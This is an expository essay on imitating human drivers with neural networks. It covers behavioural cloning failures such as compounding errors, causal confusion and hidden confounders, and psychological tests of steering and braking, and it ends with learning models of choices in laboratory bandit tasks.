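NVIDIA's more recent driving models write out reasons as they drive, which might seem to reveal the thinking that a steering log leaves out. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) starts with a model trained on images and text, including 3.7 million questions and answers about pictures and videos. Further training teaches it to write a short explanation and then produce a path for the next six seconds. Compared with a version that produced only paths, it planned up to 12 per cent more accurately in difficult cases and left the road 35 per cent less often in simulation.

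Software and human annotators, not the drivers, wrote the explanations afterwards to fit what the drivers had done. The researchers criticise earlier collections of such explanations for citing vague causes such as "sunny weather", and for mentioning events that had not yet happened when the driver acted, because the annotators had watched the whole clip. They designed their own procedure to avoid these faults, but even a careful annotator can only give a plausible reason. A driver who slowed down near a cyclist, for example, may have been looking for a house number.

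NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning, with another AI model grading the explanations. The grades rose by 45 per cent, and a measure of how well the explanations agreed with the car's actions rose by 37 per cent. Better agreement makes the explanations more informative about the model's behaviour, but not about the driver, because neither the grader nor the model has any record of her reasons. The model had also been trained earlier on text and images, so if it has a concept of right of way, it may have learned that concept from written descriptions of traffic rather than from anyone's driving.

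### Simulation and reinforcement learning

Training on recordings is called open-loop training because the model's actions don't affect what it receives next. In closed-loop training, the model drives in a simulator, where its actions do affect what it receives next. Alpamayo 2 Super, released in 2026, has 34 billion parameters according to NVIDIA, about 136,000 times as many as DAVE-2, and was also trained with reinforcement learning after its initial training. NVIDIA also announced AlpaGym, a system for closed-loop reinforcement learning, in *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*. AlpaGym is meant to expose errors that build up over time, which fixed recordings do not reveal.

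Ars Technica's *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* (2026) reports that Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles on roads and billions in simulation. Its new world model can generate scenes that drivers rarely or never meet, such as snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. Few or no recordings exist of people driving in such scenes, so the car's behaviour there cannot be a copy of theirs.

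Reinforcement learning can also remove information that a clone had acquired. A good clone of the driver who went straight seven times in ten and left three times in ten reproduces those proportions. If going straight earns slightly more reward, further training pushes its probability towards 1, and the network no longer shows how she divided her choices. Where her behaviour also earns the most reward, the network keeps it, but we can't tell whether her example or the reward is responsible.

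One way to separate the two is to train a similar system without human examples. A Wayve team did something close to this in *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels* (2018). Their network learned to steer in a simulator and converted between simulated and real images, so it needed no human demonstrations. It followed real lanes for 3 km between interventions and drove on public roads in Britain. Features that a clone shares with such a network are poor evidence of human influence on the clone.

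The American company comma.ai, which makes a driver-assistance system called openpilot, has gone furthest in placing a simulator between human drivers and the network that imitates them. For *openpilot 0.11*, released in 2026, it trained a world model with 2 billion parameters on about 42,000 hours of video from customers' cars. A much smaller network then drove inside this world model and learned to predict the actions that the world model produced, so it imitates human drivers only indirectly. The world model also receives one second of video from later in the drive, so its actions can depend on information that no driver had at the time.

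The company had earlier compared this approach with ordinary behavioural cloning. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) report that the network trained only to imitate people best predicted the path a human driver would take, but passed 5 of 24 tests of whether it could return to the centre of the lane and stay there. The networks trained in simulators predicted the human path less well but passed all 24.

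## Why a copied driver fails where the human does not

The network that Goff and colleagues trained only to imitate people seldom returned to the middle of the lane. Clones fail partly because driving logs contain too few examples of such recoveries. The logs also contain cues that accompany a driver's actions without causing them, and they omit some of what the driver saw or intended. Any of these faults can produce a clone that matches the driver's actions in the recorded situations but uses a different process to choose them, and fails when the situation changes.

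### Recoveries the driver never had to make

When Pomerleau began training ALVINN on a person's steering, he expected too few examples of recovering from mistakes, so his program added 14 altered copies of each camera image. The copies showed the road as if the van had shifted by up to 1.25 metres to either side and turned by up to 6 degrees. The program worked out these views by geometry from the camera's known position above the road. The copies also added variety on long straight stretches, which would otherwise have taught the network always to steer straight ahead.

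Each copy steered with a formula that aimed the van at the point the driver was supposedly heading for. If that point is 20 metres straight ahead and the copy puts the van one metre too far to the right, the formula gives a left-hand curve with a radius of about 200 metres.

This taught the network to recover, but not how the driver recovers. One driver might drift back to the middle over 50 metres and another might correct sharply within 10, but the formula would train both of their networks to recover in the same way.

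### How small errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much a clone's mistakes can cost if it has never learned to recover. Suppose that a drive has T steps, and that each step costs between 0, when all is well, and 1, when the car is off the road. On the driver's own drives, the clone chooses a different action from hers in a fraction ε of steps. Until its first mistake the clone is exactly where she would have been, so the chance that it has made a mistake by any given step is at most εT. After a mistake it may be somewhere she never went. Her log tells us nothing about how it will behave there, so we have to allow for a cost of 1 at every later step. The expected extra cost is therefore at most εT per step, and over the whole drive at most

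εT × T = εT²

At ten steps a second, a drive of 1,000 steps lasts 100 seconds. If ε is 0.001, the bound is 1,000 mistaken steps, so the clone could be wrong for the whole drive. If it recovered immediately from every mistake, the expected number of mistaken steps would be εT, or 1.

The clone usually loses fewer steps than this upper bound. Even if the first mistake always ends the drive, and is equally likely at every step, the clone completes 37 per cent of drives without a mistake and loses 368 steps on average. But a clone that leaves the road on most of its drives still drives much worse than the human it copies, even though it agrees with her on 99.9 per cent of held-out frames.

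Engineers can reduce the cost by asking the driver about the situations that the clone gets into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, call their method DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a clone on the driver's log.
2. Let the clone drive, and record the situations it meets.
3. Ask the driver what she would have done in each of them.
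4. Add her answers to all the earlier data, train a new clone, and return to step 2.

The error rate ε can now be measured in the situations that the clone itself meets. Let u be the most loss that one wrong action would add if the driver took over straight afterwards. The clone's extra loss is then at most uTε, plus a small amount for the training rounds. On an ordinary road u might be a few steps' worth of loss, but beside a cliff it could be the rest of the drive's.

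Ross and colleagues tried the method on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that a kart can fall off. A person supplied the steering. Clones that learned only from the person's own laps did not improve with more data, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the clone almost never fell after 5 rounds of training, and never after 15. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. A plain clone of this program often got stuck against an obstacle, a position the program had never been in.

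DAgger reveals more about the driver than extra hours of ordinary driving, because she has to respond to situations she would normally have avoided. However, the only new situations are those the clone's driving produces. If every lane is 3.5 metres wide, DAgger would never expose a clone that ignores the right-hand marking. The driver also has to report how she would steer while the clone is steering. She does not feel the car respond to her steering, so her answers may differ from what she would do at the wheel.

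### When the bound is too pessimistic or too mild

The argument for εT² assumes the worst after the first mistake and ignores how the clone learned. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) took the learning into account in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* They assumed that the clone minimises the logarithmic loss, uses one network for every step of the drive, and could in principle match the driver's policy exactly. If the driver also always does the same thing in the same situation, the expected cost grows only in proportion to T.

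This is because a whole drive then provides evidence about a single policy. Let n be the number of recorded drives, M the number of policies the network could represent, and T the number of steps in a drive. Ignoring constant factors, the chance that the clone departs from the driver at some point in a new drive is about log(M)/n, and a departure causes at most T steps of error. With 1,000 drives of 1,000 steps and 22,000 possible policies, log(M) is about 10, so the chance is about 1 per cent and the expected error is about 10 steps. The older analysis gives a limit of T²·log(M)/n, or 10,000 steps, which is useless because a drive has only 1,000.

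Foster and colleagues copied programs that controlled a simulated walking robot and played an Atari game, and the clones did no worse on longer tasks. People are harder to copy. Foster and colleagues proved that when the demonstrator's actions are partly random, the clone's error sometimes has to grow with the square of T, though not if mistakes are easy to recover from. A network that lacks some of the driver's information may also be unable to match her policy, whatever its weights.

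The old bound can also be too low for steering. It counts a step as correct only if the clone's action is identical to the driver's, but a steering angle can take any value in a range, so the clone is nearly always slightly wrong. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the clone's error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task. For example, if each step multiplied an offset by 1.01, an error of one millimetre would grow to about 15 centimetres after 500 steps and about 21 metres after 1,000.

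The result is surprising because the theorem covers systems in which disturbances die away by themselves. The proof imagines two such systems, each with its own expert, whose recordings are too alike for the learner to tell which system it is in. Each expert's corrections are safe in that expert's own system but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate either expert. Any policy that imitates the recordings well makes at least one of the two systems unstable. In simulations of such a system, doing nothing eventually worked better than every learned policy.

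The theorem applies to clones whose action changes smoothly with the situation and is either fixed for a given situation or varies by the same random amount in every situation. Clones can avoid the problem by committing to several actions at a time or by using a more complicated kind of randomness. Plain cloning also works if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of situations, which fits Arentz's experience that flights through simulated turbulence made better training data. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that when the system itself may be unstable, no method that learns only from an expert's recordings can rule out exponentially growing errors.

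These remedies make a clone steadier, but not necessarily more like the person it copies. For example, a clone can commit to eight steering angles at a time so that a theorem no longer applies to it, but nobody proposes that human drivers do so for that reason.

### Cues that accompany an action without causing it

A clone can also fail on a road the person has driven many times. The ALVINN network whose hidden units mainly detected a ditch had learned on a dirt road that was hard to tell from the ground beside it. It drove well with the ditch on its right, but in the other direction it swerved from side to side, because the ditch was now on its left and its detectors for the road itself were weak. A person can drive back along the same road, so she can't have been relying on the ditch in the same way.

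The clone fails because it relies on a cue that accompanied the person's action but did not cause it, an error called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with an imaginary car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A clone trained on images of the road and the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, and drives worse than a clone trained on the same images with the dashboard covered.

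Checking the clone against the log would not reveal the mistake. Suppose the driver brakes for 20 consecutive frames in every 1,000, and the light in each frame shows whether she was braking in the frame before. The rule "brake if the light is on" misses the first frame of braking and continues for one frame too many, so it is right in 998 frames out of 1,000. But when the clone drives, it never brakes, because it brakes only if the light is on, and the light comes on only after it has braked.

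More information can make a clone worse, because every additional input lets the network fit the log with more rules. Training favours the rule with the lowest loss, which may not be the driver's own, since hers has to deal with blurred pedestrians and distant junctions. In the log, the driver's braking switched the brake light on, so the light reliably showed what she was doing. In use, the clone's own actions control the light, so it is no longer evidence of a hazard.

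De Haan and colleagues tested the general idea in five simulated tasks, using programs as the demonstrators. They added the demonstrator's previous action to the clones' inputs. In the video game Pong, for example, a small number on the screen showed the last move. Clones with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to match clones without it, or never matched them. In Pong, they had a lower loss on held-out demonstrations but scored worse in the game.

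The same thing happened in a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues, which de Haan and colleagues reproduce. Two networks of the same design learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V from overhead images, and one of them also received the car's recent positions.

| | With recent positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
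| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision figures are uncertain, but the network that predicted the demonstrations better drove only about half as far.

Withholding history from the clone may fix its fault, but it may also remove part of the human process, because people use history too. Bratko's clone of Zalar, for example, came close to his style only when it was given the direction of the previous push.

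De Haan and colleagues' own remedy is to find out which inputs matter. They trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs, then compared the subsets in one of two ways. They either asked the expert what to do in situations where the subsets led to different actions, or let the network act on each subset and checked which earned the most reward. Both methods identified the correct inputs in two simple control tasks. Asking the expert did not work in the Atari games, but in Pong, comparing rewards selected the ball and the paddles and discarded the number on the screen.

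The choice between the two methods may not matter to engineers, but it matters for studying a person, because reward identifies the cues that are useful for the task. If a driver brakes whenever she sees a blue car, for no good reason, a search by reward would discard the colour even though it caused her to brake. Questioning her, or changing the colour in an experiment, could reveal the colour's effect.

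### Cars that stay stopped

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found causal confusion in more realistic traffic, simulated in CARLA. Their clone received a camera image, its own speed, and a command such as "take the next right". It learned from a program that had access to the exact positions of all vehicles and pedestrians. While this program waited at a red light, nearly every frame paired zero speed with no acceleration. If a wait lasts 300 frames, a clone that stays still whenever it is already still is wrong only in the last frame, when the program starts moving. Many of their clones stopped and then did not start again, which the paper calls the inertia problem.

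The demonstrator's reasons for stopping are written in its code. For example, it stopped when a pedestrian or the car in front was less than five metres away. It did not stay stopped because it was already stationary, so the clone had matched its behaviour at red lights by following a different rule. If the demonstrator had been human, we could only have inferred this difference from the clone's failure.

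Codevilla and colleagues trained clones on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. With more training data, a larger share of test drives failed because the car stood still. In most conditions, the clones trained on 10 hours did best. All the training data came from one simulated town with 2.9 km of road, so the additional hours contained many more ordinary waits but few new situations.

To address this, they trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image as well as to drive. This encouraged it to use visible signs of how fast a car should be moving, such as a bend or a clear road, instead of relying on the speed it received. In a new town with new weather, the share of successful drives rose from 66 to 90 per cent on empty streets and from 13 to 24 per cent in dense traffic, but only from 54 to 56 per cent in ordinary traffic. Some cars still failed to start. *Causal Imitative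 Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) warns that a fix for inertia can cause collisions if it only makes the car more likely to move.

Chance also affected what the clones learned. Two clones with the same design were trained on the same 10 hours of data and differed only in their random seed. One tended to rear-end other vehicles, and the other often stopped even when there was no danger. At most one of them could have learned the demonstrator's rule for braking, and probably neither had.

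### Causes that the sensors missed

The pedestrian who made a driver brake may not appear in the log. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard in the brake-light example as a hidden cause of both the braking and the light. A clone trained on such a log can't find the right cue by choosing more carefully among its inputs.

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of drones filming a motorway. The footage shows each car's position and speed but not its tail lights, which the driver behind sees. To show how much the missing tail lights can matter, the paper reduces the problem to binary variables. Let Z be what the drone records and L the tail light, each 0 or 1 with equal probability and independent of the other. The right action is 1 when Z and L are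 equal and 0 when they differ, and the driver always takes it.

For either value of Z, the drone's records show action 1 half the time. A perfect clone reproduces that frequency but has no access to the driver's reason for each choice, so it chooses at random and is right half the time, while she is right every time. More film would not improve the clone, because it already has the lowest loss that any model with its inputs could achieve.

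Zhang and colleagues also worked out when imitation, meaning getting the same results as the expert, is possible despite a hidden cause. In the simplest case, the clone receives everything that directly influenced the driver's action. The general case uses a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it affects, except that the arrows leaving the action are removed. Imitation is possible if some set of the clone's inputs blocks every remaining path between the action and the result. The clone then copies how often the driver took each action for each value of those inputs. If no such set exists, the diagram cannot guarantee success, although particular patterns in the data sometimes still make imitation possible.

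On the motorway, the tail light affects both what the driver does and whether it was the right thing to do. This creates a path from the action back to the tail light and from there to the result, and nothing the drone recorded can block it. In *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023), a speed limit that the imitator cannot see causes the same difficulty.

If the light influenced the driver but did not affect the result, the path would disappear and imitation would succeed. This helps engineers, but it also means that matching a driver's results is poor evidence that a clone thinks as she does. Suppose a driver chooses between two equally good lanes according to which song is playing. A clone that picks each lane as often as she does would get the same results, even if its choices didn't depend on the song.

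The remedy for a hidden cause is to record it or supply a substitute. Codevilla's command to take the next right substitutes for the driver's intention and lets a clone choose the correct branch at a fork. But the command came from a route planner, so it specifies where the car should go, not how a person decides. Stanford's lecture notes *Imitation Learning* observe that cloning provides no way to understand an expert's reasons, and turn to methods that infer what she wants from what she does. Such a method might infer that she prefers routes without stop signs, whereas a clone would only memorise her turns. But the notes also point out that the same data would fit a driver who wants nothing at all, one of the absurd explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann could not rule out by preferring simpler explanations.

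### ChauffeurNet and the effect of scale

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), at Waymo, found in *ChauffeurNet* that 30 million examples were not enough for plain cloning to handle complex driving, even though other software interpreted the camera images and worked the pedals. They added altered versions of the recorded drives to the training data, in which the car strayed from the driver's path and might leave the road or hit something. They also added terms to the loss that penalised such events and rewarded progress. To stop the network from copying its own past motion, they hid that motion in some of the training examples, as de Haan and colleagues describe.

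The resulting network handled complex situations in simulation and drove a real car. Bansal and colleagues report that it responded to "the appropriate causal factors", meaning those appropriate for driving. A penalty for collisions would teach a network to watch for obstacles whether or not the recorded driver watched for them. Like Pomerleau's shifted images, the additions made the clone a better driver by supplying something that had not come from the person.

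Researchers now have far more data, but it helps unevenly. A large fleet like the one behind Baniodeh and colleagues' networks will record some near-misses and recoveries that a single driver's log would lack. According to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, work from 2024 found that adding rare situations improved driving more than adding situations at random. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that the small size of public datasets had left it unclear how much additional data helps once a network controls the car. Modern training alone has not removed the failure to recover, since Goff and colleagues' clone also dates from 2025.

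More data should fix causal confusion only if it includes situations where the misleading cue and the true cause do not coincide, such as a dirt road with the ditch on its left. Codevilla's additional hours included too few of these. More records of the same kind cannot help when the cause is hidden, because Zhang and colleagues' result already assumes exact data on how often the driver takes each action in each recorded situation.

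## Learned driver models tested against human drivers

In ordinary driving, the cue a person steers by usually occurs alongside other cues, so psychologists set up situations that separate them. They hide part of the road, or vary how hard the car in front brakes, and see how the person's driving changes. Researchers can put a clone through the same situations and analyse its driving as they would a participant's. The comparison is useful only if they know how people drive in those situations, and researchers have known a fair amount about how people steer in them since the 1990s.

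### Where drivers look in a bend

Land and Lee (1994), in *Where we look when we steer*, recorded drivers' gaze and steering-wheel angle together on a twisting road. They report that the drivers relied particularly on the tangent point, where the line of sight just touches the inside edge of the bend. The drivers looked for it one to two seconds before each bend and kept returning to it on the way round.

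The direction of this point predicts the curvature of the road. Let R be the radius of the inside edge, d the car's distance from that edge, and θ the angle between the car's heading and the tangent point. Then cos θ = R/(R + d), and for small angles

1/R ≈ θ²/(2d)

If the car is 1.5 metres from the inside edge of a bend with a 300-metre radius, the tangent point is about 30 metres away and θ is 0.1 radians. If the radius is 75 metres, the curvature is four times as large, but θ only doubles.

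A driver who used this formula would have to square the angle. Murray, Reid and Davison (1998), in *Steering without Representation using Active Fixation*, used a simpler rule for a robot vehicle, turning its wheels in direct proportion to the angle at large distances. They suggested that this rule also applied to the human observations. Gaze recordings can therefore show where drivers looked without showing how they used the information. Kandil, Rotter and Lappe (2009), in *Driving is smoother and more stable when using the tangent point*, found that people steered more smoothly in the condition where they looked at the tangent point. The tangent point is therefore a useful place to look, but drivers may also use their peripheral vision.

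### Hiding parts of the road

In *Which Parts of the Road Guide Steering* (1995), Land and Horwood used a simple simulator that showed the road only through narrow horizontal strips. At moderate to high speeds, people needed to see both a distant and a near part of the road to steer accurately, but at lower speeds the near part was enough. Land and Horwood concluded that drivers use the distant part to estimate curvature and the near part to keep their position in the lane.

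Showing drivers only strips of the road can separate steering rules that a log of normal driving cannot. Driver B, who steers by points 10 and 30 metres ahead, is very hard to tell from a driver who uses points at 8 and 28.3 metres. If their eyes are 1.1 metres above the road, the two near points lie 6.3 and 7.8 degrees below the horizon, and both far points lie about 2 degrees below it. If an experimenter leaves one strip open from 1.5 to 2.5 degrees below the horizon and another from 6 to 7 degrees, Driver B can see both of his points, but the other driver can see only her far one. Moving the lower strip down by a degree hides Driver B's near point and reveals the other driver's.

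Salvucci and Gray (2004), in *A two-point visual control model of steering*, turned the idea of a near and a far point into a working model. In the symbols of driver B's rule, with c as an extra constant, it is

du/dt = a·dθn/dt + b·dθf/dt + c·θn

The first two terms are driver B's rule, written for changes in the angles. The third keeps turning the wheels until the near point is straight ahead. On the 300-metre bend, where driver B settled 0.6 metres inside the lane centre, this term reduces the error to about 0.17 metres. Salvucci and Gray's simulations accounted for steering with parts of the road hidden, recovery from a drift, lane changes, and differences between individual drivers.

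### One point or two

In a rival theory, drivers need only one point on the road to steer. In *A Unifying Theory of Driver Perception and Steering Control*, van der El, Pool and colleagues (2019) had eight people follow a winding line in a simulator at 50 km/h while simulated gusts disturbed the car's heading and sideways position. The bends and the two kinds of gust contained different frequencies, so the researchers could measure the driver's response to each separately. The responses fitted a model in which the driver steers towards a single aim point 0.25 to 0.75 seconds ahead, which is 3.5 to 10 metres at that speed.

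Kolff (2019), in *Investigating the Use of Visual Information in Lane Keeping Tasks*, repeated the strip experiment with twelve drivers and fitted the single-point model to their steering. When the drivers saw only a strip just below the horizon, they strayed from the centre line 2.6 times as much as with the whole road visible. With a single strip five to seven degrees below the horizon, they steered nearly as well as normal. Adding a fixed strip near the horizon to a lower one made almost no difference, although Land and Horwood's drivers had steered better in several of these conditions.

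Kolff's simulator showed textured road and grass instead of plain lines, which may have made the distant road harder to use. The original simulator also redrew its picture only 7.2 times a second. When the picture is redrawn 72 times a second, the position of the strips affects steering much less, so the slow redraw rate may explain part of the classic result.

When two strips were far apart, the fitted aim point lay on the hidden road between them, and drivers tended to look there too. Kolff took this as a sign that drivers were combining what they saw in both strips into one cue. But driver B, who uses two points, would steer much like a driver with a single point 20 metres ahead. With suitable weights, the two drivers respond identically to gusts of wind, and on a steady bend the single point adds 8κ to the steering while driver B's two points add 10κ. An aim point fitted between two strips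 is therefore weak evidence that the driver used only one point.

Kolff also points out that people can steer equally well in different ways. His drivers changed their aim points to suit the strips, so such experiments show what information people can steer by, which may not be what they use when they can see everything.

### When drivers correct and when they brake

These models adjust the wheel continuously. Gustav Markkula of the University of Leeds and his colleagues have proposed that drivers instead make separate corrections. On their account, evidence that the car is off course builds up until it triggers a short, pre-planned turn of the wheel. A clone could match a driver's average steering and still mistime these corrections.

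A similar idea explains why people do not brake after a fixed reaction time. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a review, describes models in which noisy evidence, such as how fast the car in front seems to grow, accumulates until it reaches a boundary and the driver acts. In a simple version, the evidence E starts at zero and grows according to

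dE/dt = k/(time to collision) + noise

and the driver brakes when E reaches 1. Suppose that the gap closes at a constant speed and the time to collision is T₀ at the start. Without the noise, she brakes after T₀(1 − e^(−1/k)) seconds. If k is 2, that is 1.2 seconds when T₀ is 3 seconds, and 2.4 seconds when T₀ is 6. A driver with a fixed reaction time of 1.2 seconds would behave the same in the first case but brake twice as early in the second.

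The noise makes the response time vary, and occasionally the driver brakes dangerously late. According to the review, one strength of such models is that they capture the whole distribution of response times, including these late decisions. A clone trained to minimise squared error learns only the average response. The review also notes that the noisy models mostly handle decisions between two options and are hard to calibrate from natural driving.

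### *Beyond RMSE*

Markkula also helped test learned models with this kind of behavioural analysis. In *Beyond RMSE* (2022), Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues trained three models on recordings of traffic on two American highways, US101 and the more congested I80. Each model received three seconds of a vehicle's movements and predicted the next five. The usual score for such predictions is the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared distance between the predicted and actual positions.

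CSP-LSTM is a neural network that also takes the movements of neighbouring vehicles as input. IPBT proposes paths to possible goals, uses neural networks to weigh them, and revises predictions in which vehicles collide. BIP-KM infers which goal best explains a vehicle's recent movements, without accounting for other vehicles.

| Model | Uses other vehicles | RMSE at 1 second (metres) | RMSE at 5 seconds (metres) |
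|---|---|---|---|
| CSP-LSTM | Yes | 0.57 | 4.49 |
| IPBT | Yes | 1.16 | 5.62 |
| BIP-KM | No | 0.59 | 6.21 |

The first behavioural test examined which vehicle goes first when one joins the highway from a slip road. Srinivasan and colleagues divided each vehicle's distance to the merging point by its speed and compared the results. If the highway car is 100 metres away at 25 metres per second and the joining car is 60 metres away at 20, the joining car has a lead of one second. In the recordings, a vehicle with a clear lead went first, and all three models reproduced this pattern almost perfectly (R² above 0.99). But BIP-KM did so without any information about the other vehicle. A model can pass this test by extrapolating each car's motion, so passing is no evidence that it has learned how drivers respond to each other.

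Courtesy lane changes are a better test, because the highway driver moves over to make room for someone else. On US101, highway drivers changed lanes significantly more often when they and the merging vehicle would have arrived within a second of each other, at least when the analysis started five seconds before the merge. None of the models showed this difference. CSP-LSTM, which had the lowest RMSE, predicted the fewest lane changes near merges on both highways.

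The human result is rather weak. Ten comparisons were made across two highways and five time windows, and only one was significant, with a p-value of 0.037. If there were no real effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would reach the usual 0.05 threshold about 40 per cent of the time. Srinivasan and colleagues also analysed only each model's most likely prediction. If drivers change lanes 30 per cent of the time in some situation, a model that gives a lane change a 30 per cent probability would never appear to predict one.

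Drivers also change lanes to avoid catching up with the car ahead. On US101 they did this more when the time to collision was short, while on I80 they changed lanes at a steadier rate, perhaps because the traffic left little room. CSP-LSTM and BIP-KM reproduced the US101 pattern fairly well, but IPBT's predictions for US101 looked more like human behaviour on I80, and no model fully captured how people drove on both highways.

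The models also generally brought vehicles within 0.3 metres of each other more often than human drivers did, though still in under 1 per cent of interactions. Part of the difference may arise because the other vehicles followed their recorded paths, so they could not make room for the predicted car as real drivers might have.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

A model's faults are easier to see when it controls a simulated car. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026), highway models learned from data crashed and left the road much more often than older rule-based models, even after calibration. One of the older models, named after the traffic researcher Peter Gipps, never crashed or left the road. The rule-based models also behaved more like the drivers in a set of German motorway recordings. Human drivers rarely crash, so the learned models failed as copies of human driving.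 The Gipps model's clean record is less informative, because its central rule is to choose a speed at which the driver could stop safely if the car in front braked.

A low average error can be just as hard to interpret in newer work. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) fits models of how people accelerate and brake near a self-driving car. All 31 models had a mean squared error below 1 on held-out trials, out of a possible 4. However, always predicting the middle of the range would also give an error of at most 1. One learned map is more informative because it showed the human driver accelerating when far from a yielding car and braking when close to it.

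*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) uses a longer list of behavioural checks, including whether simulated pedestrians hesitate more in dense traffic, accept longer gaps more readily, and step out sooner for cars that stop earlier. To test for impatience, the experimenters present the same gap repeatedly and record how long a pedestrian waits before accepting one.

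The checks also vary the speed of the approaching car, which can show whether a pedestrian judges gaps by time or by distance. A car four seconds away is 33 metres off at 30 km/h and 67 metres off at 60 km/h. A pedestrian who judges by time would treat the two alike, while one who judges by distance would be more willing to cross in front of the faster car. If people make that mistake and a model does not, the model copies human behaviour less accurately, even though it may cross more safely.

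Tests of hand-built cognitive models have focused more on response times. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) assumes that drivers act to bring about the observations they prefer and to reduce uncertainty. The researchers compared the model's braking with human response times from a meta-analysis, and its reactions to an oncoming car that strayed into the lane with those of people in a British driving simulator. They used the same parameter values for both situations, which is a harder test than fitting each separately. But they chose those values by hand to reproduce the human behaviour, so the agreement does not show that the model would have predicted it.

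### What a pass would establish

Giving a clone the same test as a person can be misleading. A network trained on ordinary camera images has no training examples of roads behind black bars, so it might steer badly because the bars are unfamiliar rather than because they hide something it needs. Experimenters could cover an equally large area of sky for comparison, or add random bars to the training images, although retraining might change the steering rule they wanted to examine.

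Suppose a clone of driver B passes a fair version of the test. It steers well when the two points he steers by are visible and badly when either is hidden, and its braking response times have the same spread as his. This is much better evidence than a low average error, because each result excludes rules that would have fitted the log. It still shows only that the clone matches his behaviour, not his process, although the situations were chosen because particular explanations predict different behaviour in them.

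The braking times, for instance, could come from accumulating evidence or from picking a random delay whose likely length depends on the time to collision at the start. An experimenter could test which by briefly letting the gap to the car in front shrink, holding it steady, and then letting it shrink again. If the evidence has not faded, an accumulator starts the second approach partway to its boundary and brakes sooner, while a model that picks a new delay starts afresh. A clone that brakes sooner must have kept some trace of the first approach, but its braking alone does not show what form that trace takes.

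## Networks trained on choices made in laboratory tasks

Many things happen at once on the road, which makes it hard to study what a driver retains from one event to the next. Psychologists study this in the laboratory with simple, repeated choices. The experimenter controls and records everything the person sees, so the data are less likely to omit an important cause of behaviour, such as the tail lights missing from the drone footage of the motorway.

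Psychologists have also spent decades developing cognitive models for these tasks. A cognitive model is an explicit hypothesis about the steps that produce a person's choices, usually written as a few equations. If a network predicts the same choices better, the equations must be missing something, but it is difficult to find out what.

### The bandit task and Q-learning

In a two-armed bandit task, named after the slot machine, a person repeatedly chooses between two options, such as two shapes on a screen. Each option gives a reward with a probability that the person does not know and that may change without warning. In one version for monkeys, one option gave a reward 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, and these probabilities swapped partway through each block of 80 trials.

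The standard cognitive model of this task is Q-learning. It gives each option a value Q, which is the reward the person expects from it. When she chooses an option and receives a reward r, the value of that option changes:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1, and r − Q is the prediction error, the difference between what she got and what she expected. A softmax rule then turns the values into probabilities. For two options A and B, it is

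P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(Q(A) − Q(B))))

where β measures how consistently she picks the option with the higher value. If β is zero, she chooses at random.

Suppose α is 0.3, β is 5, and both values start at 0.5. She chooses A and wins 1, so Q(A) becomes 0.5 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.65. She chooses A again and wins nothing, so Q(A) becomes 0.65 + 0.3 × (0 − 0.65) = 0.455.

| | Q(A) | Q(B) | Probability of choosing A next |
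|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| After choosing A and winning | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| After choosing A again and winning nothing | 0.455 | 0.5 | 0.44 |

To fit the model to a real person, a psychologist looks for the α and β that make the person's recorded choices as probable as possible. This minimises the same loss as behavioural cloning, so a fitted Q-learning model is a clone with two adjustable numbers, except that the psychologist wrote down its steps in advance. One assumption in those steps is that two values hold everything the person has learned. Many different histories could have led to a value of 0.455, and the model treats them all alike.

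### What a recurrent network adds

A recurrent network does not need that assumption. On each trial it receives the last choice and reward, along with the values of its hidden units from the previous trial, so it can carry forward any summary of the past that helps predict the next choice.

In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on about 618,000 choices by 862 people. The task had four options, each worth between 1 and 100 points, and these values drifted over time. The best of the many Q-learning variants they tried had six adjustable numbers, which allowed for forgetting and for a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice. They trained this model and a recurrent network on the choices of 690 people, then tested both on 86 others. The Q-learning model predicted 60.6 per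 cent of choices correctly and the recurrent network 68.3 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

So people's choices contain regularities that Q-learning misses, but we cannot tell from the two percentages what those regularities are. Ma and Peters mention the criticism that modelling behaviour with a network only replaces one black box with another. Researchers have tried to address this problem in three ways: they use the network to find where a cognitive model goes wrong, they make the network small enough for people to understand how it works, or they have a program write a new cognitive model as code.

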